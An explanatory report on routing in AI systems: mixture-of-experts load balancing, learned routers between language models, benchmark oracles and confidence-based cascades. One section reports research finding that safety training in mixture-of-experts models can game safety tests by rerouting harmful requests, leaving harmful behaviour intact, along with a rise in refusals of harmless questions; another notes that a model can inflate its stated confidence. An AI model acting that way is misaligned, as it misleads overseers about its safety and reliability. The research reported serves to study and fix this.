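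The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes routing that became unstable late in training despite the bias and an added loss. By then the router has mostly settled, and a fixed step may shift the biases too far in response to an unusual batch. Beam's developers therefore kept the step constant during an early warm-up and then shrank it smoothly to zero, which they found made routing much more stable. Wang and colleagues had seen a similar problem with a step of 0.01, ten times their usual one, when the biases fluctuated late in training and the balance got worse. Beam also uses a balancing loss within each text, five times as strong as DeepSeek-V3's, to keep the load even on data unlike its training data.

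Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), is larger than DeepSeek-V3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion, or 3.7%, are active for each token. Its router selects 16 of 896 experts, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. Kimi K3 replaces the fixed step for adjusting biases with a method called Quantile Balancing. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* explains that a fixed step lags when the load changes suddenly, while the new method follows the distribution directly and reacts faster. With the fixed step in the worked example, A's bias fell by 0.05 both after the first batch, when A had twice the average load, and after the second, when it had 1.5 times the average.

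Moonshot also reserves a small number of spare experts during training, and proves that they are enough to balance any load. DeepSeek-V2, an earlier model, balanced the load between chips as well as between experts. Chips can be equally busy even when the experts on them aren't, so engineers can solve part of the hardware problem without changing which experts process a token.

### What the experts specialise in

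Researchers have long disagreed about what experts specialize in. Some have found experts for broad subjects such as coding or biology, while others have found that experts mostly respond to surface features of grammar. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), which describes this dispute, argues that experts do narrower jobs. One expert in the model ERNIE handles linking words such as "and" and "or", and one in the model OLMoE handles citations of patents and court cases. Experts in early layers tend to deal with the forms of words, those in middle layers with grammar, those in deeper layers with subject knowledge, and those in the last layers with formatting.

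Each expert may do more than one narrow job. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, broke the internal state of two models into thousands of features, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable thing, such as a topic or a turn of phrase. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select it, and they sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning. If each expert had a single subject, its 20 features would all fall into one group. On average they fell into 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 expected from random sorting.

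An expert's features are more closely related than chance would make them, but they cover many separate subjects, so a single label rarely captures what the expert specialises in. The exact figures depend on how finely one divides the groups. Lasy and colleagues used the features to write a description of each expert, then tested how well a language model could predict the router's choices from it. For gpt-oss-20b, these descriptions scored 0.49, compared with 0.30 for descriptions based on which tokens each expert received.

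Lasy and colleagues offer two theoretical reasons for the mixture. Unrelated subjects seldom come up together, so one expert can handle several of them with little interference. Balancing may also contribute, because a small batch of text covers few subjects, and a router that has to use all the experts on it must spread tokens from the same subject among them. DeepSeek's finding that models do better when they balance over a whole batch is consistent with this.

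Some apparent specialisation by subject is really specialisation by word, since legal and medical texts use different vocabularies. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) examined which individual neurons inside the experts are used for different kinds of text. In OLMoE, the overlap in neurons between kinds of text was 24%. It rose to 48% when the comparison included only tokens that appeared in all 18 groups of text, so vocabulary explains part of the difference. The model still used different neurons for the same tokens in different kinds of text, so context matters too.

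### Even load without useful routing

An even load is weak evidence that the router makes good choices. A router that picked experts at random would also spread the load evenly over a large batch. In the worked example, the load became perfectly even when the router sent token 4 to its two lowest-scoring experts.

Wang and colleagues also tested a version of the bias update that takes larger steps when the imbalance is larger. With its best-balanced setting, the busiest expert's excess load fell from 4.4% to 2.8%, but the model's quality also fell slightly, with perplexity rising from 9.50 to 9.53. A difference in perplexity that small could be chance, but the result gives no sign that better balance improved the model.

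Uneven use of experts can also be correct. Suppose 90% of the data calls for one kind of processing and 10% for another, with one expert suited to each. A common measure of how many experts are effectively in use is 1 divided by the sum of their squared shares, which here is 1/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2. A router that raised this number to 2 would have to split the tokens evenly, sending many of them to the wrong expert.

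*Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (2026) tested balancing on artificial data in which each example came from a known, simple expert. A penalty for uneven use could make training less likely to succeed within the time allowed, even when the true experts had produced equal shares of the data. These experts are far simpler than a language model's, so the result shows that balancing can do harm, but not how often it does.

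Some balancing is clearly worth having, since Shazeer and colleagues' model did much worse without it. Balancing helps by giving every expert enough training to be useful. To confirm that it has, an engineer has to compare the model's predictions under different ways of routing, because token counts don't show whether an expert is useful.

### Skipping layers and stopping early

DeepSeek-V3 runs eight selected experts for every token, however easy the token is to process. Other designs vary the amount of work. In adaptive computation time, which Alex Graves proposed in 2016, a network processes an input repeatedly and learns when to stop, with a penalty for each extra step. In Mixture-of-Depths, a 2024 design from Google DeepMind, a layer's router sends a fixed quota of the highest-scoring tokens through the layer, and the rest skip it. Selecting those tokens requires knowing the later ones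 in the text, so a model writing new text has to guess which tokens would have made the quota. Early exit lets a token skip the remaining layers once an intermediate layer can predict the next word well enough. It can also be used to draft several words quickly with the early layers, which the full model then checks. The large models described above get most of their savings from choosing among experts instead, and Kimi K3, like DeepSeek-V3, selects a fixed number of experts for every token.

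### When safety depends on the route

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. In a mixture of experts, this training can change the experts that produce harmful answers, or it can change the router so that it sends such requests to experts that already produce refusals. Both changes improve the model's score on a safety test, but rerouting leaves the harmful behaviour in place inside experts that the model may still use for other requests.

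*Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary safety training relied on such rerouting. Restoring the model's original routing after training made the safety gains collapse. This is gaming that arises inside the network without any intent, because training rewarded safe answers and changing the route was one way to produce them.

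Their remedy first freezes the router and retrains the experts most closely linked to unsafe answers. It then freezes the experts and trains the router to send harmful requests along the routes that previously led to refusals. This second step also protects harmless requests, which can otherwise be routed to experts that have become quick to refuse. In one test, omitting it raised the model's refusal rate on harmless questions by 12 percentage points.

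Liang and colleagues tested the method on three open models with up to 47 billion parameters. It made refusals much more reliable, including against attacks designed with the method in mind, and preserved the models' general abilities. They also compared it with an earlier approach that keeps the router's choices close to those of an already safe model. The earlier approach can stop routing from drifting during later training, but it does not by itself correct an expert that gives unsafe answers.

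## Learned routers between language models, tested on benchmarks

The routers in DeepSeek-V3 train together with their experts, but a router between finished language models can't change its candidates. It has to learn what each model does well from past questions and graded answers, then predict from a new question alone which model will succeed. This prediction is p_i(x) in the routing rule.

Most of these routers use a separate language model, the encoder, to turn the question into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Questions with similar meanings get similar lists. The routers differ mainly in how they make a prediction from the embedding. Because users control the wording of the question, these routers are vulnerable to deliberately altered queries.

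### RouteLLM: learning from preferences

Isaac Ong and colleagues published RouteLLM in 2024. It chose between GPT-4 and a much cheaper open model, Mixtral 8x7B. Most of its training data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two anonymous models the same question and vote for the answer they prefer.

One version of RouteLLM learns a list of numbers for each model, much as DeepSeek-V3 learns one for each expert. If q is the question's embedding, shortened to the same length, and s and w are the lists for the strong and the weak model, the router computes, in simplified form:

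P(people prefer the strong model) = σ(q·s − q·w)

If q·s is 1.9 and q·w is 1.1 for a question, the difference is 0.8, which σ converts to a probability of 69%. The question goes to the strong model if the threshold is 50% and to the weak one if it is 75%. Raising the threshold saves money but may lower quality, so the threshold serves the same purpose as the cost weight λ.

The savings were large for the time, up to half the cost according to *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026). But a vote records which answer somebody preferred, and when both answers are correct, that preference may depend on tone or length. A router trained on votes will then send questions to the more expensive strong model that the weak one would have answered correctly.

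Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, retrained RouteLLM to choose between GPT-5 and the cheaper Qwen3-235B. Over ten test sets, RouteLLM averaged 67.7%, against 66.0% for GPT-5 alone, and cost 11% less. The higher average came from two sets. RouteLLM scored 55.3% to GPT-5's 48.5% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 81.2% to 69.9% on ArenaHard, a set of open-ended requests where another model grades the answers. On the other eight sets, the two scored within about half a point of each other.

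Qwen3 alone beat GPT-5 on both of those sets. A fixed rule that sent both sets to Qwen3 and everything else to GPT-5 would have achieved about one point of the 1.7-point gain. The rest came mostly from ArenaHard, where RouteLLM did better than either model alone, so it must have distinguished some requests that suited Qwen3 from those that suited GPT-5.

### Looking up similar questions

A nearest-neighbour router needs hardly any training. It stores the embeddings of past questions along with each model's results on them. For each new question, the router finds the k stored questions with the most similar embeddings and uses each model's success rate on those to estimate how well it will do on the new one.

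Suppose someone asks how many ways six people can sit round a table if two of them refuse to sit next to each other. The router looks up the question's five nearest neighbours. Its candidates are a small model at $0.001 a question, a large one at $0.02, and one specialised in mathematics at $0.004.

| Stored question | Similarity | Small model | Large model | Mathematics model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
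| Seat five people in a row, keeping two apart | 0.91 | wrong | right | right |
| Seat eight people round a table | 0.88 | right | right | right |
| Count the necklaces possible with seven beads | 0.80 | wrong | wrong | right |
| Choose a committee of four from ten people | 0.74 | right | right | right |
| Draw up a seating plan for a wedding | 0.70 | right | right | wrong |
| Estimated success | | 60% | 80% | 80% |

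If a right answer is worth $0.50, λ is 2 per dollar. The small model scores 0.60 − 0.002 = 0.598, the large model 0.80 − 0.04 = 0.76, and the mathematics model 0.80 − 0.008 = 0.792. The router therefore sends the question to the mathematics model.

The wedding question is on the list because it shares a subject with the new question, though it requires no counting. Some routers weight each neighbour by its similarity to the new question, which reduces the influence of such poor matches. With this weighting, the estimate for the mathematics model rises to 83%, while the estimate for the large model stays at 80%.

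Five neighbours give a very rough estimate. A single changed result moves it by 20 points, and its standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation, is about 18 points for a model that is right 80% of the time. This is too coarse to separate two models 12 points apart. Using more neighbours reduces the noise, but the added ones resemble the question less. In one experiment Lu and colleagues used 750 neighbours, which brings the standard error down to about 1.5 points. A group that large can show which models are good at combinatorics, say, but is little help in predicting which will solve one particular seating problem.

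### Very different methods, similar scores

Li and colleagues built LLMRouterBench because researchers had been testing routers with different models, questions and training data. It covers 33 models and 21 datasets, with about 390,000 graded answers (rounded up to over 400,000 in the abstract). One part compares 20 small models, each with seven to nine billion parameters, on 15 datasets. The routers are trained on 70% of the questions and tested on the other 30%.

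| How the model is chosen | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| At random | 48.8 |
| RouterDC, the weakest router in this comparison | 61.3 |
| Always the best single model, Qwen3-8B | 68.0 |
| Avengers, the best router | 71.9 |
| The best model for each dataset, picked in hindsight | 73.1 |
| Oracle | 91.6 |

The best router, Avengers, gained 3.9 points over the best single model, about a sixth of the gap between that model and the oracle. It is among the simplest methods. It sorts the training questions into 64 groups by similarity and sends each new question to the model that did best on the group it most resembles. MODEL-SAT, which trains about 14 billion parameters, scored almost exactly the same as Avengers.

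Better embeddings made little difference. When Li and colleagues replaced their 7-billion-parameter encoder with a 23-million-parameter one, Avengers' score fell from 71.9% to 71.0%.

Lu and colleagues found the same crowding among 21 routing methods on five other benchmarks, and named it the routing plateau. The five best methods differed by 0.22 points on average, and none of the comparisons they could test among those five was statistically significant. The nearest-neighbour router finished in the top three on every benchmark. The plateau remained when they accounted for each model's cost.

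### Why the routers stop there

Li and colleagues say the routers fall short of the oracle because they fail to find the right model when only one has the answer. On 410 of their test questions, at most three of the 20 small models were right. Avengers solved 24.6% of these questions. Choosing a model at random would have solved at most 15%, so Avengers had learned a little about which models to choose for them. Li and colleagues suggest that routers need better estimates of difficulty and ways to choose rarely successful models more often.

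Lu and colleagues place the difficulty at an earlier step, predicting from the question whether a model will answer it correctly. They found that routers chose each model at almost the same rate on hard questions as on the full set. The routers kept sending hard questions to the models with the best overall records, although correct answers to those questions were spread more evenly across the pool.

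Another test measured how often a router ranked a model that had answered a question correctly above one that hadn't. On Nine-by-30k, a benchmark that Lu and colleagues built themselves, the nearest-neighbour router did so 66.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The trained routers ranged from 63.7% to 66.7%.

On one benchmark, routers with similar scores picked different models for between 16% and 70% of the questions, depending on the pair. But in the typical pair, only about one in ten of these disagreements had one router right and the other wrong, and each router was right in about half of those cases.

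Lack of training appears to explain little of the routers' shortfall. Lu and colleagues raised the number of training questions from 23,027 to 302,371, used a larger encoder, and trained the encoder and router together. Eight routers improved by an average of 1.24 points but remained 13.3 points below the oracle. The nearest-neighbour router, with the extra data and larger encoder but no joint training, matched their average of 69.4%. Lu and colleagues conclude that further progress may need evidence gathered while the models are answering, such as the beginning of an answer.

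That conclusion is plausible, but the failure of the tested routers doesn't prove it. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* separates three quantities: the oracle's gain over the best single model, the most any router could gain from the question alone, and the gain an actual router achieves. Experiments measure only the first and third. The second lies somewhere between them, so a better method might still find a pattern that the tested ones missed.

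In its own experiment, with eight small models and four test sets, the best router recovered between 7.5% and 14.4% of the oracle's gain. Each set had only 200 or 300 questions, so the results are consistent with the best of the tested policies gaining nothing over the best single model, or gaining as much as 19 points on the HellaSwag test set.

### How guessing raises the oracle's score

The unknown middle quantity matters because the oracle gets credit for answers that nobody could have predicted. Consider a question with four options and a pool of models that know nothing about it. One model that guesses is right 25% of the time. The chance that at least one of n independent guessers is right is 1 − 0.75^n:

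| Number of guessing models | Oracle's score (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25 |
| 2 | 44 |
| 4 | 68 |
| 8 | 90 |
| 20 | 99.7 |

Now suppose that eight models all know the answers to the same 60% of a test and guess on the rest, getting a quarter of those right. Each scores 60% + 10% = 70%. The oracle scores 60% + 0.4 × 90% = 96%, because at least one model guesses correctly on about 90% of the remaining questions. The models all know the same things, so no router working from the questions can expect to gain any of those 26 extra points.

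Guessing may also raise the oracle's score in practice. In the eight-model experiment, the best model scored 60.7% on MMLU, a four-option exam, and the oracle scored 91.3%. Real models share many of their errors, so guessing should help the oracle less than the table suggests. Guessing also can't explain the oracle's whole lead, because the oracle still beat the best model by 20 points on GSM8K, where the answer is a number and a blind guess rarely succeeds.

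Asking the same question several times exposes only some of the luck. Lu and colleagues' ten-try check left most of the gap in place, but it corrects only for models whose answers change between tries. A model that can't answer a question may still choose option C every time, and the oracle gets credit whenever C is right. On Nine-by-30k, the benchmark used in that check, answers to some questions also earn partial credit for sharing words with a reference answer, so the oracle can gain from whichever model happened to phrase its answer most like the reference.

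Chen measured the bonus from wavering as the oracle's lead over a ceiling. The ceiling is the score of a policy that is given every model's chance of success on every question but must choose one model before that model answers. For 11 open models on GSM8K, the best single model scored 96.3%, the ceiling was 99.0% and the oracle scored 99.4%. Of the 3.1 points between the best single model and the oracle, 2.7 were therefore below the ceiling. However, reaching the ceiling requires each model's chances of success, which no real router has.

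When the pool contains a model that rarely fails, perfect routing gains less over the best single model, and luck adds less to the oracle's score. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, Chen (2026) collected 30 answers to each of 500 competition problems from three models. Nemotron Nano (nine billion parameters) and Nemotron Super (49 billion) both averaged 96.1%, and Llama 3.3 (70 billion) averaged 76.2%. Choosing the best model for each problem would have added 1.3 points to Nano's score, and the oracle would have gained another 0.6 through luck. Asking Nano three times produced at least one right answer about as often as asking each model once.

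With only one answer kept per model, a benchmark's oracle score could have been anywhere from 97.4% to 98.6%, depending on which answers were kept. That 1.2-point range is almost as large as the gain from perfect routing.

Fowler and colleagues, most of whom work at Martian, a company that sells routing, got a more hopeful result with a wider selection. They ran 21 models ten times each on 16 benchmarks and found that the usual way of computing an oracle could inflate its accuracy by up to 8.7%. After they corrected for this, the oracle still averaged 88.8%, compared with 82.4% for the best model on each benchmark, and its error rate was 54% lower on average.

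The two results are compatible, because mixed work gives different models more room to excel than a single set of mathematics problems does. But Fowler and colleagues' corrected oracle, like Chen's ceiling, is given each model's chance of answering each question correctly. The 54% is an estimate of what a router could achieve with perfect knowledge of those chances, and a company can't expect it from a router it could install.

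*Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs* (2026) proposes a stricter oracle for choosing among several ways of running one model. It counts a candidate as right only if it succeeds in two independent tries. With ten candidates that are each right 10% of the time, the oracle scores 9.6% instead of 65%, which is close to the 10% a real router could achieve. The stricter oracle can still benefit from luck. With two models that are right 80% and 92% of the time, it scores 94.5%, above the 92% achieved by always using the better model.

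### When the work changes

All these tests use new questions of the same kinds that the routers trained on. *Agent-as-a-Router* (2026) introduced CodeRouterBench, which also tests routers on a kind of task they didn't train on. It has about 10,000 coding tasks in ten categories. Nine categories contain tasks that a model answers in a single turn, and the benchmark uses 7,080 tasks to measure what each model can do. The tenth tests whether what a router learned from single-turn tasks carries over to work on whole software projects, in which a model has to plan several steps, find its way among files and debug repeatedly. Its 176 tasks come from SWE-bench Verified and three other collections, filtered to remove any that closely resembled the training tasks.

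A router can do worse than random choice if the preference it has learned is wrong for new tasks, and LLMRouterBench shows how this could happen. GPT-5 was the best of 13 leading models on LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems, solving 85.7%. On SWE-bench, which tests repairs to real software projects, it solved only 16.7% in Li and colleagues' set-up, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 35.3% and choosing a model at random solved 23.3%. A router trained only on problems like LiveCodeBench's could therefore send every repair to GPT-5 and do worse than random choice.

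Including such tasks in training fixed the problem in this case. Avengers-Pro, a version of Avengers that also weighs cost, was trained on 350 SWE-bench tasks. When set to prioritize accuracy, it solved 35.2% of the 150 test tasks, almost the same as Claude Sonnet 4. The retrained RouteLLM could choose only between GPT-5 and Qwen3, and Qwen3 was no better at repairs, so RouteLLM's score stayed at 16.7%.

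### When a router beats one good model

LLMRouterBench compares routers with the best single model of the 13 leading ones, which is the comparison that matters to a buyer. Costs here are relative to GPT-5, the best of the 13 on average.

| Policy | Average accuracy (%) | Cost (GPT-5 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Always Qwen3-235B | 55.7 | 6 |
| Always GPT-5 | 66.0 | 100 |
| Avengers-Pro, cheapest setting that matches GPT-5 | 66.0 or better | 68 |
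| Avengers-Pro, most accurate setting | 68.6 | 98 |
| The best model for each dataset, picked in hindsight | 69.2 | 101 |

A good router can therefore cut costs by about a third at equal accuracy, or raise accuracy by 2.6 points at almost equal cost. Both figures are slightly too high, because Li and colleagues picked the settings by their results on the test questions, and a company would have to pick them beforehand.

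Buying a router doesn't guarantee either benefit. The automatic router of OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, averaged 49.7% on the nine datasets for which it had results. On the same datasets, GPT-5 averaged 65.6%, and choosing randomly among Li and colleagues' 13 models averaged 55.0%. OpenRouter's router chose from a different, larger pool, but that pool included GPT-5, so the router could have sent every query to GPT-5. HybridLLM, a learned router between GPT-5 and Qwen3, and FrugalGPT, a cascade between the same two, also scored lower than GPT-5.

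The last row of the table suggests that a person could have achieved most of the successful routers' gains by finding the best model for each kind of work and writing down a rule. A company whose requests arrive already sorted, with invoices from one program and bug reports from another, may not need a learned router. A learned router is more useful when different kinds of request arrive through the same channel and software has to tell them apart.

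Routing also needs candidates with different strengths. Li and colleagues found that the oracle's score rose quickly with the first few models and slowly after that, and that a small pool of strong models did better than a random pool of the same size. Even perfect routing can add little when one model already answers 96% of the questions correctly, as in Chen's test. If a right answer is worth $0.50, a gain of 1.3 percentage points is worth about two-thirds of a cent per question, before subtracting the cost of building and running the router.

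A router's advantage can disappear when it receives unfamiliar kinds of requests. Suppose a router scores 2.6 points higher than the best single model on familiar requests and 10 points lower on unfamiliar ones. It breaks even when about 21% of requests are unfamiliar, and does worse than the single model above that share. An engineer can estimate the loss on unfamiliar requests before launch by leaving one kind of task out of the training data and testing the router on it.

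Cost estimates need a similar check, because a few very long answers can dominate them. In Chen's test, six of Llama's 15,000 answers reached the limit of 65,536 tokens. Measured by the square of an answer's length, a rough stand-in for computing effort, those six accounted for 60% of Llama's total. A sample of a few hundred answers would probably have included none of them, so a router that learned c_i from that sample would have greatly underestimated Llama's cost.

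## Cascades that escalate when a small model is unsure

Escalation in a cascade can depend on the cheap model's answer as well as the question. Software computes a confidence score for that answer and sends the question to a more expensive model if the score falls below a threshold. This works only if the low-scoring answers are the ones the second model would improve.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *FrugalGPT*, applied the idea to commercial language models, whose prices then differed by up to a hundredfold. FrugalGPT trained a separate small language model to score each answer, then searched for the best order of models and a score threshold for each. It matched the best single model at up to 98% lower cost. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) cites a more modest result from the FrugalGPT paper, in which the system matched GPT-4 on one benchmark at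 a fifth of the cost.

Savings on that scale are not guaranteed with newer models. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLCascadeRouter*, ran FrugalGPT on ten of LLMRouterBench's test sets. FrugalGPT averaged 66.4, against 65.1 for GPT-5 alone, and cost only 0.4% less. A lower threshold would have saved more money but might have lowered accuracy.

In *AutoMix* (2023), the small model checks its own answer against the text it was given, so no trained scorer is needed. A few examples in the prompt guide the check. These checks are unreliable, so a router trained on as few as 50 examples sets how much weight they get. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) reports that AutoMix cut costs by more than half.

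### When a cascade costs more

Every question pays for the small model, and some pay for the large one as well:

expected cost = c_small + P(escalate) · c_large

This is less than c_large only if P(escalate) is below 1 − c_small/c_large. With the earlier prices of $0.001 and $0.02, the cascade saves money as long as it escalates fewer than 95% of questions. With GPT-6 Sol at $0.007 and Astra at $0.035, the limit is 80%.

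c_small should include the cost of measuring confidence, which can cancel the saving. Suppose a cascade from Sol to Astra escalates 30% of questions. With one Sol answer each, the average cost is $0.007 + 0.3 × $0.035 = $0.0175, half the price of always using Astra. If the system instead asks Sol every question five times and escalates when the answers disagree, the five answers cost $0.035, as much as one answer from Astra. With 30% of questions still escalated, the average is $0.0455, which is 30% more than always using Astra. Even if OpenAI charged only once for processing the question, the average would be $0.0375, still more than Astra alone.

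The formula also assumes that escalated questions take the same amount of computing as any others. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) measured the energy used by three cascades, each between two small open models. Escalating a quarter of the questions saved 26% to 63% of the energy that the larger model would have used alone. Escalating half saved 37% in the best case, but in the worst case it used 0.5% more energy than the larger model alone. Low-confidence questions can be unusually long, so escalating them takes more energy.

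### Four sources of confidence

| Source | When it is available | Extra cost per question | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | After one answer | Almost none | A provider that reveals them |
| Agreement among repeated answers | After several answers | One more small-model answer per repeat | Answers that software can compare |
| Stated confidence | Before or after the answer | A few tokens or a short second request | Only the ability to ask |
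| Probe of internal activations | Before the answer | Reading the question once | Access to the model's internals, and graded answers for training |

A language model computes a probability for each token as it writes, so obtaining these probabilities takes almost no extra computation. In *Knowledge Access Beats Model Size*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) averaged the logarithms of these probabilities over the whole answer and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1. They accepted answers that scored at least 0.5, which corresponds to a geometric mean token probability of at least 22%.

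They tried this on 152 questions about the people in a long series of conversations that the models had not seen. The small, 8-billion-parameter model answered 96% of the questions without escalating them. The cascade's answers scored only 13.0% on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer. When asked about someone's marital status, the small model typically made up a plausible answer, and plausible words have high probabilities. More escalation would hardly have helped, because the large model scored 13.7% on its own. When the system looked up relevant passages and added them to the prompt, the small model answered every question without escalating, and the score rose to 30.5%.

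Token probabilities work much better when the question contains everything needed to answer it. In *StartLux-Decision*, Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026) built a cascade from a single model, which answers a multiple-choice question at once if its top option has a probability of at least 90% and otherwise reasons first. On 7,800 computer-generated problems, the largest version answered 39% at once and got 96% of those right. On the rest, reasoning raised accuracy from 57% to 93%, correcting 1,783 errors and introducing 94.

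Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree is an expensive way to tell if it is unsure. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) scores agreement among five answers as 0 when all differ, 0.69 when four agree, and 1 when all agree. Its agreement-based router needed five answers from each of five candidate models before it could choose one. On MATH, a set of competition problems, this router cost $77.88 and got 92.4% right, while always using the most expensive candidate cost $40.00 and got 92.0% right. Agreement also doesn't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

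Stated confidence is the easiest signal to obtain, because it is available even when the provider returns only text. It is also the signal a model can inflate most directly.

A probe is a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, trained to predict whether a model will succeed from its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A cascade can use the probe's prediction as soon as the small model has processed the question, so it can escalate without first generating an answer it would discard.

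### What probes can predict

Lugoloobi and colleagues had several models answer mathematics and programming questions many times, graded the answers, and trained a probe for each model to predict its success. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On 5,000 MATH questions, the probe for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model scored 0.85. A predictor that used only the words in the question scored 0.76, and one that used only its length scored 0.68.

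A router that used these probes matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at its high reasoning setting while cutting the cost by about 70%. However, using the same model's medium setting for everything saved about as much, with 91.4% accuracy for $11.78. In one configuration, the probe router reached 91.7% for $10.35, about 12% less than the medium setting cost and 0.3 percentage points more accurate. A two-model cascade using a probe matched the medium setting's accuracy at 17% lower cost.

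Lugoloobi and colleagues also report that probes get worse as a model reasons more. From low to high reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the average AUROC of its probes fell from 0.78 to 0.64. About four-fifths of that fall comes from one test of 30 competition problems from 2025. At the high setting, the model missed only two of them, far too few to measure how well a probe detects failure. On MATH, the AUROC stayed near 0.85 at every setting. The best evidence for a real decline is a test of 2,975 other competition problems, where the AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.69.

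How well a probe works also depends on the questions it was trained on. For GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning, a probe trained on MATH scored 0.86 on MATH, but one trained on GSM8K's school problems scored only 0.66 on it.

### A better score may change nothing

Some systems use confidence to choose among answers they already have. *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) audits one in which three copies of gpt-oss-120b work together on olympiad mathematics. At each turn, every copy privately submits an answer and a confidence score, and the most confident copy speaks to the group.

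Jiang and colleagues compared this rule with four others, including majority vote and random choice. All five picked a correct answer between 49.0% and 50.1% of the time, with random choice lowest. Even an oracle reached only 54.9%. The three copies were so alike that only about one decision in nine offered both a right and a wrong answer, so the choice of rule couldn't affect the rest.

They also trained a router to predict which answers were correct. Its AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.72 for stated confidence, but it was no better at choosing among answers. Its most useful input was the number of rounds the discussion had lasted, which is the same for every candidate answer and so can't help choose among them. Huang and colleagues prove that a prediction with a smaller error can lead to a worse decision. Suppose escalating is worth 0.10 and stopping is worth 0. Estimates of 0.25 for escalating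 and 0.15 for stopping have a larger total squared error than estimates of −0.10 and 0, but only the first pair leads to the right choice, which is to escalate.

In a cascade, a confidence score should rank right answers above wrong ones. If the threshold is meant to represent a probability, the score should also be calibrated, so that about 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. In the audit, gpt-oss-120b's stated confidence averaged 79%, but 52% of its answers were right. A threshold of 70% would have kept three-quarters of its answers, of which only 59% were right.

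Calibration is often easy to repair. Jiang and colleagues used graded answers to fit a curve that maps stated confidence to actual accuracy, then applied it to other questions. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 28 percentage points to less than one. The same 70% threshold would then have kept 14% of the answers, and 91% of those were right.

Such a curve can't supply information that the original score lacks. With Gemma, another open model, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.44 in mathematics, so higher confidence went with slightly worse answers. Picking the most confident copy gave the right answer 36.2% of the time, compared with 47.4% for picking at random. The chosen copy may also give the group a different answer from the one that won it the turn, which happened about a fifth of the time in the main audit.

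Combining different models doesn't necessarily help. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* reports a test on GSM8K in which taking the most confident model's answer corrected the best single model's errors on 10% of the questions but replaced its correct answers with wrong ones on 13%.

Calibrated scores also become overconfident when a system picks the answer with the highest score, an effect called the optimizer's curse. Zhuang and colleagues used one of their models to grade other models' answers. When it gave an answer 80–90% confidence, the answer was right 92% of the time. When it selected the highest-scoring of 32 candidates, answers in the same confidence range were right only 78% of the time. To correct this, they fit the calibration curve on the answers that the whole system returns.

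### Predicting failure and choosing a remedy

Some systems have several places to escalate to. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk*, ran gpt-oss-120b on 4,181 competition problems in four ways. On the 423 problems held back for testing, the results were:

| Method | Average tokens | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| One direct attempt | 18,200 | 56.3% |
| Repeated self-correction | 47,600 | 78.5% |
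| A planner, an executor and a reviewer | 401,900 | 84.9% |
| Group deliberation | 622,100 | 88.9% |

After the direct attempt, the researchers showed the model the problem and its own final answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. This estimate predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.885, and predicted whether any of the other three methods would help with an AUROC of 0.854.

The estimate was much worse at showing which method to use. For 8.8% of the problems, the planner team was the cheapest method that worked. Averaged over the possible thresholds, only about 17% of the problems that the estimate flagged for the planner team were in this group. For group deliberation, the corresponding figures were 4.2% and 10%. A low estimate indicates that the first answer is probably wrong, but the estimate can be equally low for a problem that needs one more check and a problem that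 needs a whole team.

Yang and colleagues also tested a simple gate based on the confidence the model reported before answering. The gate kept the direct attempt if confidence was at least 70% and used self-correction otherwise. It solved 78.0% of the problems with 45,000 tokens per problem, while a language model asked to choose among all the methods solved 73.8% with 71,300. Using self-correction on every problem solved 78.5% with 47,600. Compared with that, the gate used about 5% fewer tokens and solved two fewer problems, so even a good prediction of failure helped little here.

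### Which tasks and languages get the large model

Hossen and colleagues tested cascades on questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. The small models had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and the large ones 3 to 4 billion. The researchers measured the small model's confidence as the gap between the probabilities of its top two answer options. They escalated the half of the questions with the smallest gaps and compared this with escalating a random half.

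Escalating when the small model had low confidence helped on two of the three kinds of task. It beat random escalation by 1.4 to 4.7 points in reading comprehension and by 2.5 to 5.6 points in sorting texts by topic. On questions that tested knowledge and reasoning, it gave no consistent benefit. Even on the fifth of those questions where they were most confident, the small models were wrong 63% to 86% of the time. The large models could have corrected some errors, but low confidence was barely better than chance at identifying which ones, with an average AUROC of 0.51.

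A single threshold for all languages also sent questions in some languages to the large model much more often than questions in others. In the most extreme case, two languages' escalation rates differed by 30 percentage points. English had the lowest rate in five of the nine combinations of task and model family, and averaged 44%. The small models were more confident in English, so fewer English questions fell into the bottom half by confidence.

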